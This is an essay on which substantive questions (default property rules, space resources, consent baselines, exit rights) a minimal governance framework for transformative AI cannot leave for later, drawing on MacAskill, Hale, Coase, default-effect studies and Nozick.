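# Substantive Choices That a Minimal Framework for Transformative AI Cannot Defer

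## What a minimal framework is and what it means to defer a question

A minimal framework is a small set of binding rules that would keep order in a world with transformative AI while leaving questions of value open. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. People who propose such frameworks often expect transformative AI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, and they doubt that anyone alive today knows what a good society would look like after that. They would therefore fix very little at the start, such as a ban on war and a procedure for changing the rules, and leave religion, the good life and the long-run use of the universe to people with more time and better advice. Procedural minimalism is the view that such a framework is legitimate because it fixes procedures and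 not outcomes or values.

A minimal framework depends on being able to leave questions for later, but some questions cannot be deferred. For example, if founders write nothing about property, the existing owners keep it.

William MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes the kind of society a minimal framework might serve. A viatopia is a halfway stage that is "on track for a near-best future" without anyone having to know yet what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that an education keeps options open, and to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before choosing a direction. The concept differs from two older approaches. Utopians aim at an ideal end state, and later generations have tended to find their ideals repellent. Protopians (the word is Kevin Kelly's; Karl Popper called the approach piecemeal engineering)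 solve the most urgent problem and then move on to the next. MacAskill objects that the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that tackling the most urgent one first gives no way to choose between, for example, curing disease as fast as possible and slowing down to gain wisdom and security.

MacAskill's list of conditions for a viatopia is provisional. Part of it adapts the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a whole society could include material abundance, scientific and technological capability, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to gain from trade and avoid war and other wasteful competition. The remaining conditions concern steering. A viatopia would keep many different futures possible, help people reflect on their values, arrange collective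 deliberation so that better arguments win over time, and use decision procedures that give people as much as possible of what they value. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these structures. The long reflection, a proposed long period of moral deliberation before humanity takes irreversible steps, is one of several possible versions of viatopia.

This is much more than a ban on war, and parts of it conflict. Structures that nobody can easily overturn themselves close off options. Giving "people" as much as possible of what they value also requires first deciding who counts as people and what happens when their wishes conflict. MacAskill leaves the concrete design to later essays, which is reasonable for an essay that sets out a concept, but anyone who drafts an actual framework has to write down some answer to these questions.

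### Why founding rules might last

Founders have usually been able to count on their mistakes being temporary. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton used an original cross-national historical dataset and found that only half of national constitutions survive more than nineteen years. Founding rules enforced by AI might last far longer, resulting in lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard or impossible to reverse.

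Lock-in is harder to define exactly, as MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If it means that nobody is able to leave a state, the definition misses a ruling group that could change course but never wants to. If it means that one state of society probably persists, the definition misses a world in which regimes come and go but whose long-run character still depends on a single early event, such as which country first became dominant. MacAskill prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave in *AGI and Lock-in*: a feature of society locks in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. "Notable" and "much less" are matters of degree, so lock-in is too. Under this definition, adopting a framework could be a lock-in event even if later generations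 rewrote every clause, provided that the adoption strongly shaped what they wrote.

Suppose that one country or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants a constitution to hold indefinitely. It trains an AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches skilled people across most mental work) to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or builds every military and police system to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that encode what a neural network has learned) in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the enforcing systems learn and change, operators reload the original AGI and check the newer versions against it. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them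 what they meant. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to it.

Past constitutions fell because soldiers changed sides, judges reinterpreted the text, founders died or rivals invaded. This arrangement removes or weakens each of those causes. To the objection that nothing in history has stayed fixed for long, MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. The analogy shows only that past change does not guarantee future change. The case that history will settle depends on a chain of assumptions, above all that engineers can give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and can tell that they have succeeded. MacAskill does not treat lock-in as certain. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century,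 mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Lock-in can also happen gradually. A government that can secure itself for ten years may use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought's essay applies the same reasoning to thin rules. The whole world might commit only to some minimal moral norms, and those norms might lead to a far more thorough lock-in. Keeping the rules minimal therefore does not by itself protect against lock-in. A natural remedy is an amendment procedure, which the AGI would enforce along with the other rules. This keeps the content of the rules open, but it makes who may use the procedure, and what resources they bring to it, the most durable part of the arrangement.

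### When a question cannot wait

To defer a question is to leave it unanswered now so that people can answer it later with the options still open. Saying nothing about a question does not always achieve this. In *The Will to Believe*, the philosopher William James called a choice "forced" when there is no option outside the alternatives. The choice to "go out with your umbrella or without it" is not forced, because a person can stay at home, but the choice to "accept this truth or go without it" is. A Princeton lecture note on the essay, also titled *The Will to Believe*, gives the general form. "Do X now or don't do X now" is always a forced choice, because declining is in effect choosing not to do X.

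A forced choice may still be harmless to get wrong, so forcedness is only part of the test. A question resists deferral when three conditions hold together:

A minimal framework cannot defer a question when (a) every available option, including inaction, amounts to an answer, (b) that answer takes effect before deliberation ends, and (c) it changes who deliberates or what they can bargain with.

If some course is neutral, people can take it while they deliberate, and they lose nothing by waiting if the answer has no effect until deliberation is over. The condition about who deliberates matters most, because it separates mistakes that people can correct from mistakes that change the people who would correct them. A badly drafted traffic code may do harm for ten years, but broadly the same citizens, with the same means, can redraft it.

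A minimal framework can defer the question of which religion is true, even though an individual may well be unable to. James held that leaving the matter open carries the same risk of losing the truth as answering yes or no. A framework's founders can let people worship as they like, and no court or treaty then has to rely on any one creed. Believers and unbelievers reach the later discussion with roughly the numbers and property they would otherwise have had. Toleration does disadvantage faiths whose adherents think the state must enforce them, compared with faiths that make no such demand. Deferral also depends on people staying able to change their minds. MacAskill imagines a zealot who uses future technology to make their own belief unshakeable, and parents might do the same to their children. Whether to permit that is a separate question, and it fails the test for deferral badly, because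 leaving it open settles in advance what some of the deliberators will conclude.

The question of who owns unclaimed resources, such as asteroids or other star systems, cannot be deferred. With no rule, whoever arrives first keeps what they find. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. Common ownership and a complete ban are also possible answers. Any of these would take effect as soon as somebody could launch, which might be soon after superintelligence and long before philosophers had agreed on a theory of property. The first allocation would also affect later discussion of who should own what. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill thinks plausible, that allocation could last indefinitely, and its winners would enter every later negotiation already owning most of the resources in question. Free trade afterwards would not fix this, because even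 ideal markets only use up the available gains from trade, and they can do so while one person owns nearly everything and billions own almost nothing.

The nearest thing to deferral in this case is a moratorium. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests an international agreement not to send settling probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval. A moratorium is still an answer, because it stops the leading space power from taking what it otherwise would and gives weaker states a say they would otherwise lack. But even when a question cannot be deferred, some answers are less final than others. People can lift a ban, for example, but they may have no way to undo a finished land rush.

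Constitution drafters have long deferred questions. In *Deciding not to decide*, the legal scholars Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) examined 981 national constitutions and found that 579 of them, or 59 per cent, explicitly left at least one of 120 listed issues to ordinary legislation. Drafters did this mainly because reaching agreement can take too much time and goodwill, which Ginsburg and Dixon call decision costs, and because an early answer may turn out to be wrong, which they call error costs. Typical deferred issues include judges' retirement ages and legislators' salaries. More surprisingly, drafters most often deferred the qualifications for citizenship, which they left to later law in a quarter of the constitutions that deferred anything. Burundi's 1962 constitution provided only that people would gain, keep and lose citizenship according to rules in later legislation.

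Under the three-part test, this was not deferral. Somebody had to elect or appoint the legislature that would write the citizenship law, and some rule, perhaps one left over from the previous regime, had to determine who could do so. The more careful drafters wrote down an interim rule. Haiti's 1950 constitution, for example, left the franchise to later legislation but entitled women to vote in municipal elections until the legislature acted.

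Interim answers also tend to persist. Ginsburg and Dixon warn that legislatures may never get round to the questions that founders leave them. Iraq's constitution required a review committee to propose amendments within four months, but it took nearly a year to form the committee, and its proposals were still stalled in parliament when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. In Canada, the clause that lets legislatures override certain Charter rights was extremely controversial in 1982, but by 2006 a party leader's proposal to prevent its use found little support. In both cases, ordinary politics could have reopened the matter and did not, even though no AGI was enforcing the text.

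### Research that can wait and rules that cannot

A separate dispute among AI strategy researchers is about which questions to study now. AI systems may soon do far more thinking about the future than people can today. On one view, researchers should therefore put off any question about the later stages of the transition unless they find a particular reason to study it now. Work on how to divide galaxies, or on the precise terms of deals with advanced AI systems, would wait until the world's capacity for such research had grown a hundredfold. By a rough guess, that is five years away, with a range of one and a half to fifteen.

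The main reply comes from estimating what an hour's work on a question today is worth. Let p be the probability that more than a hundred times today's effort goes into the question before anyone needs the answer, and let V be the value of an extra hour's work today if that doesn't happen. The hour is then worth about (1 − p)V, plus a remainder of less than pV/100. It loses about half its value if p is 50 per cent, and about nine tenths if p is 90 per cent. But the best question in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another, so a 50 per cent chance of later help is a reason to give a question lower priority, but seldom a reason to drop it. If returns are also logarithmic, so that the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent, the best plan gives much more than a token effort even to questions that will probably get later help.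 Compared with an equally important question that no later help will reach, a question with p at 50 per cent gets half as much time, and one with p at 90 per cent gets a tenth as much.

The disagreement is over how high p can reasonably go. Those who resist postponement find it hard to justify a value above 90 per cent, because outside researchers may lack access to the best systems, ideas may need years to win acceptance, and AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. Those who favour postponement think p can easily exceed 90 per cent for questions that come up well after AI help has become cheap. They argue that people living before the industrial revolution could safely have bet that humanity would be better at thinking about space by the time anyone went to the moon. Work done today also matters mostly in worlds where the help never arrives, and it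 is unclear whether researchers have more influence over those worlds or less. Both sides rely mostly on judgement for their values of p.

For a minimal framework, though, the size of p settles less than one might expect. When scholars postpone an inquiry, they wait longer for a better answer. When a government or a treaty conference postpones a rule, some other rule applies in the meantime. It can therefore be sensible to leave the theory of galactic property to better-advised successors but a serious mistake to leave the first launches unregulated. Even those who would postpone most research want people to work out now which early actions will be hard to reverse.

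MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much can wait, since there is little point in searching by hand for drug candidates if AI is about to transform drug discovery. Other problems arrive too early to leave to more advanced AI. If a group used moderately advanced AI to seize a country, it would also control whatever superintelligence came later, and nobody else could use that superintelligence to restore the old balance of power. Some opportunities to act also close. The last major space treaty lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, which could still be in force when space resources become reachable.

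MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example is a bargain that is available only before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of reaching superintelligence first. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, because even a fifth would be enormous. Both therefore have reason to sign a binding agreement to share before the race is decided, but afterwards the winner has no reason to sign. If the two governments postponed the question until they understood it better, and the race ended in the meantime, only one of them would still have anything to offer. The example assumes that the agreement can be made binding, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard, although they hope AI will help.

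This leads to the self-undermining objection. If the founders of a framework call it legitimate because it settles no questions of value, but they cannot avoid settling some, then that justification fails.

The strength of the charge depends on which questions are unavoidable and how much each one matters. The most likely candidates are what rule applies when the parties have agreed on nothing, which lawyers and economists have argued over since the 1920s; how to treat people and states that refuse to join; who starts with what; how many new people and digital minds (computer systems that may have experiences or interests) anyone may create; which digital minds count as members; and which irreversible acts, such as settling space, anyone may take while deliberation continues.

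## Default rules and the baseline for consent, 1923 to 2026

Even if founders try to settle as little as possible by leaving everything to agreement, a default rule still applies wherever people have not agreed on something else. How well each person would do under that rule affects what they can get in a bargain. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the law professor Robert Hale gave the classic account of how one default rule, the law of property, shapes every "voluntary" bargain in a market economy.

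### What each side can withhold

Hale was reviewing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted governments to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts and leave most other economic matters to voluntary dealings. Carver described the protection of property as stopping non-owners from using force against owners. Hale replied that the law also stops non-owners from peacefully handling the owner's things. The owner can lift that ban for anyone and charge for doing so.

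Someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying release from a legal duty to leave the peanuts alone. The same law matters far more to a worker with no money. No law forbids him to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any of the food that exists, farm any field or run any machine without the owner's consent. He may be able to choose between employers, but he must accept one employer's terms or starve. Hale concluded that the law itself pushes him into wage work.

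Employers face pressure too, because workers can refuse to work and customers can refuse to buy. A slave owner feeds his slaves because hungry slaves work badly, whereas an employer who pays more than subsistence usually does so because his workers could leave. Hale called this pressure coercion as well, without meaning it as a criticism. On his account, income is payment for not withholding labour, land, savings or a willingness to take risks. The law creates the power to withhold land, but a person can physically refuse to work whatever the law provides.

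Hale also compared taxation to a streetcar conductor giving change. The conductor hands $4.95 to a passenger who paid with a five-dollar bill and five cents to one who paid with a dime, which looks like favouritism to anyone who didn't see what each paid. Similarly, it may seem monstrous to tax one man $9,990,000 on an income of ten million and another man nothing on an income of ten thousand. Hale, who had in mind incomes that do nothing to encourage production, argued that the law had given both men their incomes in the first place, so the tax was more like change than confiscation unless something else justified the gap between them. Whether the tax takes something from the rich man or corrects what he received therefore depends on the baseline used.

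The most thorough recent criticism of Hale's view is *Are Markets Coercive?* by the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026). He argues that if enforcing a right to exclude others is coercion, then a person who refuses to give up a kidney coerces the patient who needs it, since the law also protects people's control of their own bodies. Hale also held that moving control of a factory from its owner to a union or to officials would neither add to nor reduce the total constraint. Zwolinski objects that if Sweden and North Korea count as equally coercive, the concept is useless for comparing societies. He prefers to treat whether coercion exists as a question of fact, and then to weigh each instance by the importance of the options lost, the alternatives that remain and how direct the compulsion is. A town with a single employer paying subsistence wages does badly on this test, and a competitive labour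 market with a safety net does much better.

This is a strong objection to people who quote Hale to show that markets are tyrannical. But it does not apply to his claim that the terms of a bargain depend on what the law allows each side to withhold, which is the part of his argument that matters most for a minimal framework. Zwolinski accepts that property restricts the options of non-owners and that the legal starting point is a human construction.

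### When an offer is a threat

People usually think that threats invalidate consent and offers do not, but the two can be hard to tell apart because both have the form "I will do this if, and only if, you do that." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to tell threats from offers in his 1969 article "Coercion". Roughly, one person coerces another when he credibly says that he will make some action less attractive to her, and she refrains from it partly for that reason. He usually does this with a threat, which, unlike an offer, would leave her worse off than some baseline, the situation against which an offer, threat, harm or benefit is measured. Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events".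 But "expected" can mean what people predict will happen or what they have a right to expect, and these may differ.

In one of Nozick's examples, an owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, since the slave would have been beaten anyway, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, since he should not be beaten or enslaved at all.

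In another standard case, a man in a boat finds a drowning swimmer and will rescue him for ten thousand dollars. Compared with what would have happened if the boat had not come along, this is an offer, because the swimmer would have died. If the man has a duty to rescue people when he easily can, the same proposal is a threat to withhold something he owes the swimmer. Hale had observed that the law forbids many harmful acts but compels few helpful ones, and a legislature that introduced a general duty to rescue would turn many such offers into threats.

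Nozick thought that when the two baselines diverge, the one the recipient prefers should apply. The slave would rather not be beaten, so he faces a threat. Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences in every case, but this has strange results. On his view, an employer who warns a worker who does nothing all day that he will lose his job is coercing him, because the worker would like to be paid anyway.

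Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) made the moral baseline explicit and remains the starting point for most later work. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means violating his rights. The threat is coercive only if he also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener's *Coercion* illustrates this second condition with two threats. A threat to trample someone's flowers would not entitle them to kill, but a threat to cut off their arm might entitle them to damage a car.

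Wertheimer's test fits much of what American courts say about contracts, plea bargains and blackmail, but applying it requires knowing people's rights before judging whether they have consented. Hale had already pointed out in 1923 that if coercion means pressure by unjustified acts, condemning some pressure because it is coercive is circular reasoning. Founders who adopt a moralised test of consent therefore adopt a view about who is entitled to what, and can't use people's consent to justify that view.

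David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, tried to define coercion without moral premises. Suppose a destitute man on an island accepts work for a pittance. If he would be just as destitute without the employer, the job is an ordinary offer. If the employer keeps him there by preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive, because the man's position should be compared with what it would be without that interference. This test works well when the employer burns the boats, but it is less clear how to apply it when he owns all the trees and declines to sell any wood. Deciding whether he is interfering or only keeping what is his requires knowing whether he should own the trees.

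The leading power in AI might one day offer its medicines and cheap energy to states that join its framework, and nothing to states that don't. Whether this is a generous invitation or a threat depends on whether outsiders had any claim to those benefits, and on whether the leading power was stopping them from producing their own.

### Bargaining away from the rule

An economist might reply that the starting rule matters less than lawyers and philosophers think, because people can trade their way out of a bad one. Ronald Coase made this argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year, three steers destroy six, and a ton is worth $1. If the cattle-raiser must pay for the damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3. If he need not pay, the farmer will offer him up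 to $3 not to keep the third steer, so keeping it costs him the $3 he could have had. He therefore keeps the same number of animals under either rule, provided that bargaining costs nothing.

The same reasoning applies to two towns on a river. Suppose a plant is worth 100 a year to the upstream town, and its waste does 60 a year in damage to the downstream town. Nobody can filter the waste, both towns know these figures, negotiation is free, and the towns split the gains from any deal equally.

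If the downstream town has a right to clean water, it will accept any payment above 60 to put up with the waste, and the upstream town will pay anything below 100. They settle on 80. If the upstream town has a right to discharge waste, the downstream town would pay at most 60 to close the plant and the upstream town would want at least 100, so they make no deal and the plant runs.

| Default rule | Payment | Upstream town | Downstream town | Total |
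|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to clean water | Upstream pays 80 | +20 | +20 | +40 |
| Right to discharge | None | +100 | −60 | +40 |

The plant runs under either rule, and the towns together gain 40. But the downstream town gains 20 a year under one rule and loses 60 under the other. Coase acknowledged that the rule alters the distribution of income and wealth, and wrote that the parties have nothing to trade until the law has established who holds the right.

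He also thought it "very unrealistic" to assume that bargaining costs nothing, since people have to find each other, negotiate, write contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. Suppose this would cost the two towns 50. Under the right to clean water, a deal would gain them only 40, so they make none and the plant never opens. The right to discharge is then more efficient. But if the waste does 140 of damage, it would be better to close the plant. Under the right to discharge, closing it would again take a deal that gains the towns 40 but costs 50 to make, so the plant runs at a net loss of 40. The founders therefore cannot use efficiency to choose a rule unless they already know roughly how much the activity is worth and how much harm it will do.

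The default also affects what people threaten to do. Suppose the plant is worth only 10 to the upstream town and does 60 of damage. Under the right to discharge, the upstream town can collect anything up to 60 for leaving it closed. It might even draw up plans for a plant it does not want. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might similarly enlarge his herd to get a bigger payment, but thought such manoeuvres would not affect the final size of the herd. They can still greatly affect who ends up with the money. If states may build anything they have not agreed to leave unbuilt, the ones that can plan the most alarming projects will collect the largest payments.

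### Defaults designed to be unwelcome

Lawyers often advise courts to fill gaps in a contract with whatever most parties would have wanted, which saves the parties from having to write it down. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), argued that the law should sometimes use a penalty default instead, a rule that at least one party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to raise the matter and reveal what it knows.

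American commercial law supplies a reasonable price if a contract for goods omits the price, but courts will not enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can state the quantity much more easily than a court can work it out later, and the rule gives them a reason to do so. Ayres and Gertner gave a similar explanation for the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the court refused to award the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. The ruling gave customers who stood to lose an unusual amount from delay a reason to tell the carrier.

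A moratorium on claims in space might work as a penalty default, because it would give everyone who wanted to mine asteroids a reason to negotiate. But the pressure would fall mainly on countries ready to launch, and they might accept poor terms to get the moratorium lifted. Penalty defaults also depend on people bargaining their way out of a bad rule, and often people do nothing.

### Evidence that people stay with the default

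Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that in April 1998 began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Employees hired earlier had to sign up. In mid-1999, 86 per cent of those hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49 per cent of those hired in the year before, who had had longer to join. At the same length of service, 37 per cent of the earlier group had been in the plan.

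The company had to pick a contribution rate and an investment for people who expressed no preference, and it chose 3 per cent of pay in a low-risk money market fund. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, but many of the automatically enrolled kept it. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees taking the default as investment advice. As a result, many missed part of their employer's matching contribution, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) reprints a passage describing simulations from an earlier version of the study, in which automatic enrolment could leave total savings lower after a few years than a plan that required people to decide. The default got more people to save but led some of them to save less than they otherwise would have.

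Later work also found smaller long-run effects than the enrolment figures suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine such plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income, after allowing for job changes and early withdrawals.

*Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) tested defaults in a choice that took less effort to change than a pension plan. It asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. 42 per cent chose to be donors when the default was not to donate, compared with 82 per cent when the default was to donate and 79 per cent when there was no default. The article also reported consent rates between 4 and 28 per cent in European countries with opt-in rules, and between 86 and almost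 100 per cent in those with opt-out rules. Actual donations differed far less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised them by about 16 per cent. Doctors and relatives also influence whether a donation takes place, and a person who never opted out may never have thought about donating.

Defaults may also change how much people value things. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They first had Cornell students trade tokens with a fixed cash value, and the tokens changed hands about as often as theory predicted. They then gave mugs to a randomly chosen half of a group of 44 students. If owning a mug didn't affect how much a student wanted it, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have been sold. Between one and four were sold in each of four rounds of trading. The typical owner asked for $5.25 and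 the typical buyer offered less than $3.

In another version, a third group chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums of money. Like the owners, these students would go home with either a mug or cash, but they valued the mug at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87, while the owners wanted $7.12. Plott and Zeiler (2005) found no such gap for mugs when they trained their subjects, let them practise and kept their decisions anonymous, so the result depends on how experimenters run the study.

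If the effect holds for towns as well as for mugs, the downstream town in the river example might pay at most 60 to avoid the waste but demand 120 to accept it. Even with free bargaining, the plant would then stay closed if the town had a right to clean water and run if the plant had a right to discharge. The same could happen without a psychological effect if the town were poor, because the most it could pay might be far below what it would accept. Either way, the damage has no single value that the founders could look up before choosing the rule.

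It is uncertain how far these studies generalise. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. The effects varied a great deal and tended to be weaker in environmental decisions. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022), a broader analysis that covered defaults together with reminders, labels and other ways of presenting choices, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

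Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, which inflates the average of published studies. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the broader analysis for this, and the average effect fell to 0.04. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, the evidence was inconclusive, and the effects varied so much that some techniques may still work well. The corrected average is therefore a reason to distrust the figure of 0.68, but a weaker reason to doubt the enrolment results, which come from a company's own records rather than many small experiments.

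None of these studies covered governments, which have lawyers and much larger stakes. But governments are also subject to inertia, as the stalled review of Iraq's constitution shows, and a state that benefits from the default has good reason to let talks drag on.

### What consent leaves open

The rule "nothing without everyone's consent" has no content until somebody sets the default, though it sounds as if it settles no questions of value. In the river example, it could mean that the upstream town may not discharge waste unless the downstream town agrees, or that nobody may close the plant unless the upstream town agrees. Switching from one reading to the other costs one of the towns 80 a year.

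If the towns chose the default by consent, they would need an interim rule for the river until they agreed, and the town that rule favoured could refuse anything worse for itself. Using another round of consent to choose the interim rule would raise the same problem.

Defenders of consent can reply that some baselines are much less controversial than others. Almost everyone accepts that people should not attack others without provocation. Nobody seriously defends the baseline on which the slave owner is making a generous offer, and a treaty signed under threat of bombing is not consensual on any plausible baseline. As Zwolinski's kidney example suggests, people who disagree completely about property still agree that strangers have no claim on one another's organs. Founders could therefore make a ban on unprovoked force their default and truthfully describe it as common ground between rival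 theories of justice. This is a good reply because it preserves much of what people want from consent. For example, the default would void bargains made at gunpoint without first requiring a complete theory of rights.

A ban on unprovoked force is less useful for things that no one yet uses. Suppose a company lands a beacon on an asteroid and claims the whole asteroid. A year later a second company lands on the far side, harms nobody and starts to mine. The first company's machines then push the second company's equipment off the surface. If the beacon made the first company the owner, the second was trespassing and the first was defending its property. Otherwise, the first company made an unprovoked attack. The ban cannot settle the dispute, because the companies disagree about which of them provoked the other. Hale made the same point in his reply to Carver when he argued that enforcing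 property means using force against people who have used none.

Founders might protect only things that somebody is using, so that pushing working equipment aside counts as force no matter who owns the ground. This rule stays close to what people already agree on, but someone must still decide whether one mine amounts to using a crater, an asteroid or a whole star system. Founders could also require the first arrival to leave enough and as good for others, as John Locke did. A ban on unprovoked force is compatible with either rule, and with auctions, common ownership or a moratorium, so founders need another basis for choosing.

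## Nozick's framework for utopia (1974) and what it already settles

Founders who cannot agree on one set of rules might let groups with different rules live side by side. Robert Nozick developed this idea in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In Parts I and II he defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people's lives, liberty and property and enforce their contracts. It also stops people who refuse to join from enforcing their own rights in risky ways, and compensates them for this. In Part III he intended to justify the same state without his theory of rights, by presenting it as a "framework for utopia" under which communities with very different ideas of a good life can coexist.

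### A world that anyone may leave

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you would like to live in, including its inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power. If they dislike your world, they can imagine a better one and move there, and so can the people they imagine. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an association, and a world that some people may not leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable if no member can imagine another lasting one that they would rather live in.

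You could not make yourself an absolute monarch in a stable association, because your subjects would leave and set up the same world without you. An association is stable only if no smaller group could make all its members better off by leaving together. Suppose a founder and four others produce 100 units of goods a year, and the four could produce 90 without him. If the founder demands 40, the others have only 60 to share and would do better by leaving. The founder can keep at most 10, which is what his presence adds.

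He also need not accept much less than 10. If one association offers him 6, another that would gain as much from him can offer 8, and a third can offer 9. People can imagine any number of associations, so the existing ones cannot collude to keep the offers down. Nozick concludes that each member of a stable association receives his marginal contribution, meaning what the others gain from having him there. The exception is an association whose members all accept some other principle, such as equal shares.

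Nozick calls this argument intuitive, and he does not prove that any stable association exists. If a community's total benefit grew with the square of its membership, for example, everyone would keep leaving for a larger one. The freedom to leave also needs an extra rule to protect people. A founder could imagine slaves whose greatest wish was to be his slaves, and they would never leave, whatever other associations offered. Nozick therefore forbids founders to design inhabitants in a way that the founders know will produce such wishes. A company that trained digital minds to want nothing more than to work for it would seem to break this rule.

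### Rules that the model does not need

In the real world, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick names some forty people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra and the Buddha, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Even if one kind of society were best, he doubts that anyone could design it in advance. He would rather let people try many communities and leave the ones they dislike. A community may therefore be much stricter than the state. It may restrict which books circulate, or refuse to let members opt out of sharing their income equally. Members' main protection against such rules is that they can leave.

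Nozick lists four ways reality differs from the model, and later discusses children as a further problem. He concedes that a close approximation of the model might be worse than a large departure from it, because meeting only some of its conditions could do harm. Founders also have to supply a rule for each difference.

People cannot create the neighbours they want, so someone with unusual ideals may find too few others to form a community. Nozick later noted that about six per cent of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. That is enough people to fill many villages, but a community with a much rarer ideal might need land or subsidies from people who do not share it. Nozick holds that a lone dissenter has "no right that the others cooperate in making his nonconformity feasible." A community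 also may not conscript members. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that forcing one person to join might give many others the community they want. If the aim were only to match as many people as possible with their ideal communities, forced membership would sometimes be the best policy, so the ban on it needs another justification.

In the model, one association can affect another only by attracting its members, but real communities also share rivers, air and borders. Nozick therefore wants a central authority to settle disputes and to stop communities from seizing one another's people or assets. But as Bader observes, nothing in Part III determines what anyone's assets are. The Stanford Encyclopedia article presumes that the framework enforces the same rules of property and contract as the minimal state. If so, Part III depends on a large part of the theory it was supposed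 to do without.

Moving is costly, and so is finding out what other communities are like. Suppose that over ten years a worker will contribute 100 to her community, and that others would pay her nearly that much. If moving would cost her 40, her own community can keep her by paying a little over 60. Bader concludes more generally that stability doesn't show people are content unless leaving costs nothing. A state that wanted people to reach the communities they preferred might have to do more than a minimal state does, such as help them move. If founders say nothing about these costs, the person who wants to leave bears them, which strengthens her current community's bargaining position.

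Some communities will also try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Nozick asks how to enforce freedom of movement against such communities but doesn't work out an answer. He rejects compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people joining new communities, because he considers them paternalistic. An official who wanted to tell members of a closed community about life elsewhere would need a right to enter it or broadcast into it, and founders would have to decide whether the community could refuse.

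### Debts, children and closed communities

Nozick has the central authority enforce each person's right to leave, then raises several hard cases. One member trained at the community's expense and promised to use her skills there. Another has family obligations, and a third committed an offence for which the community wants to punish him. It is also unclear what leavers may take with them. Nozick says only that the principles will be complicated.

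Bader finds a deeper conflict between Nozick's theory of rights and his argument for utopia. Under the theory of rights in Parts I and II, a community may hold people to a contract in which they promised to stay. But the argument of Part III requires an unrestricted right to leave, because a member who changes her mind and cannot leave no longer lives in the community she prefers. Nozick even thinks that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), a proposal for political communities that would replace nation states, takes nearly the opposite position and would not let anyone sign away the resources needed to leave or the right to know about other communities. The two rules could lead to very different outcomes for someone who signed a lifetime contract with a Mars settlement at twenty and wanted to return at sixty.

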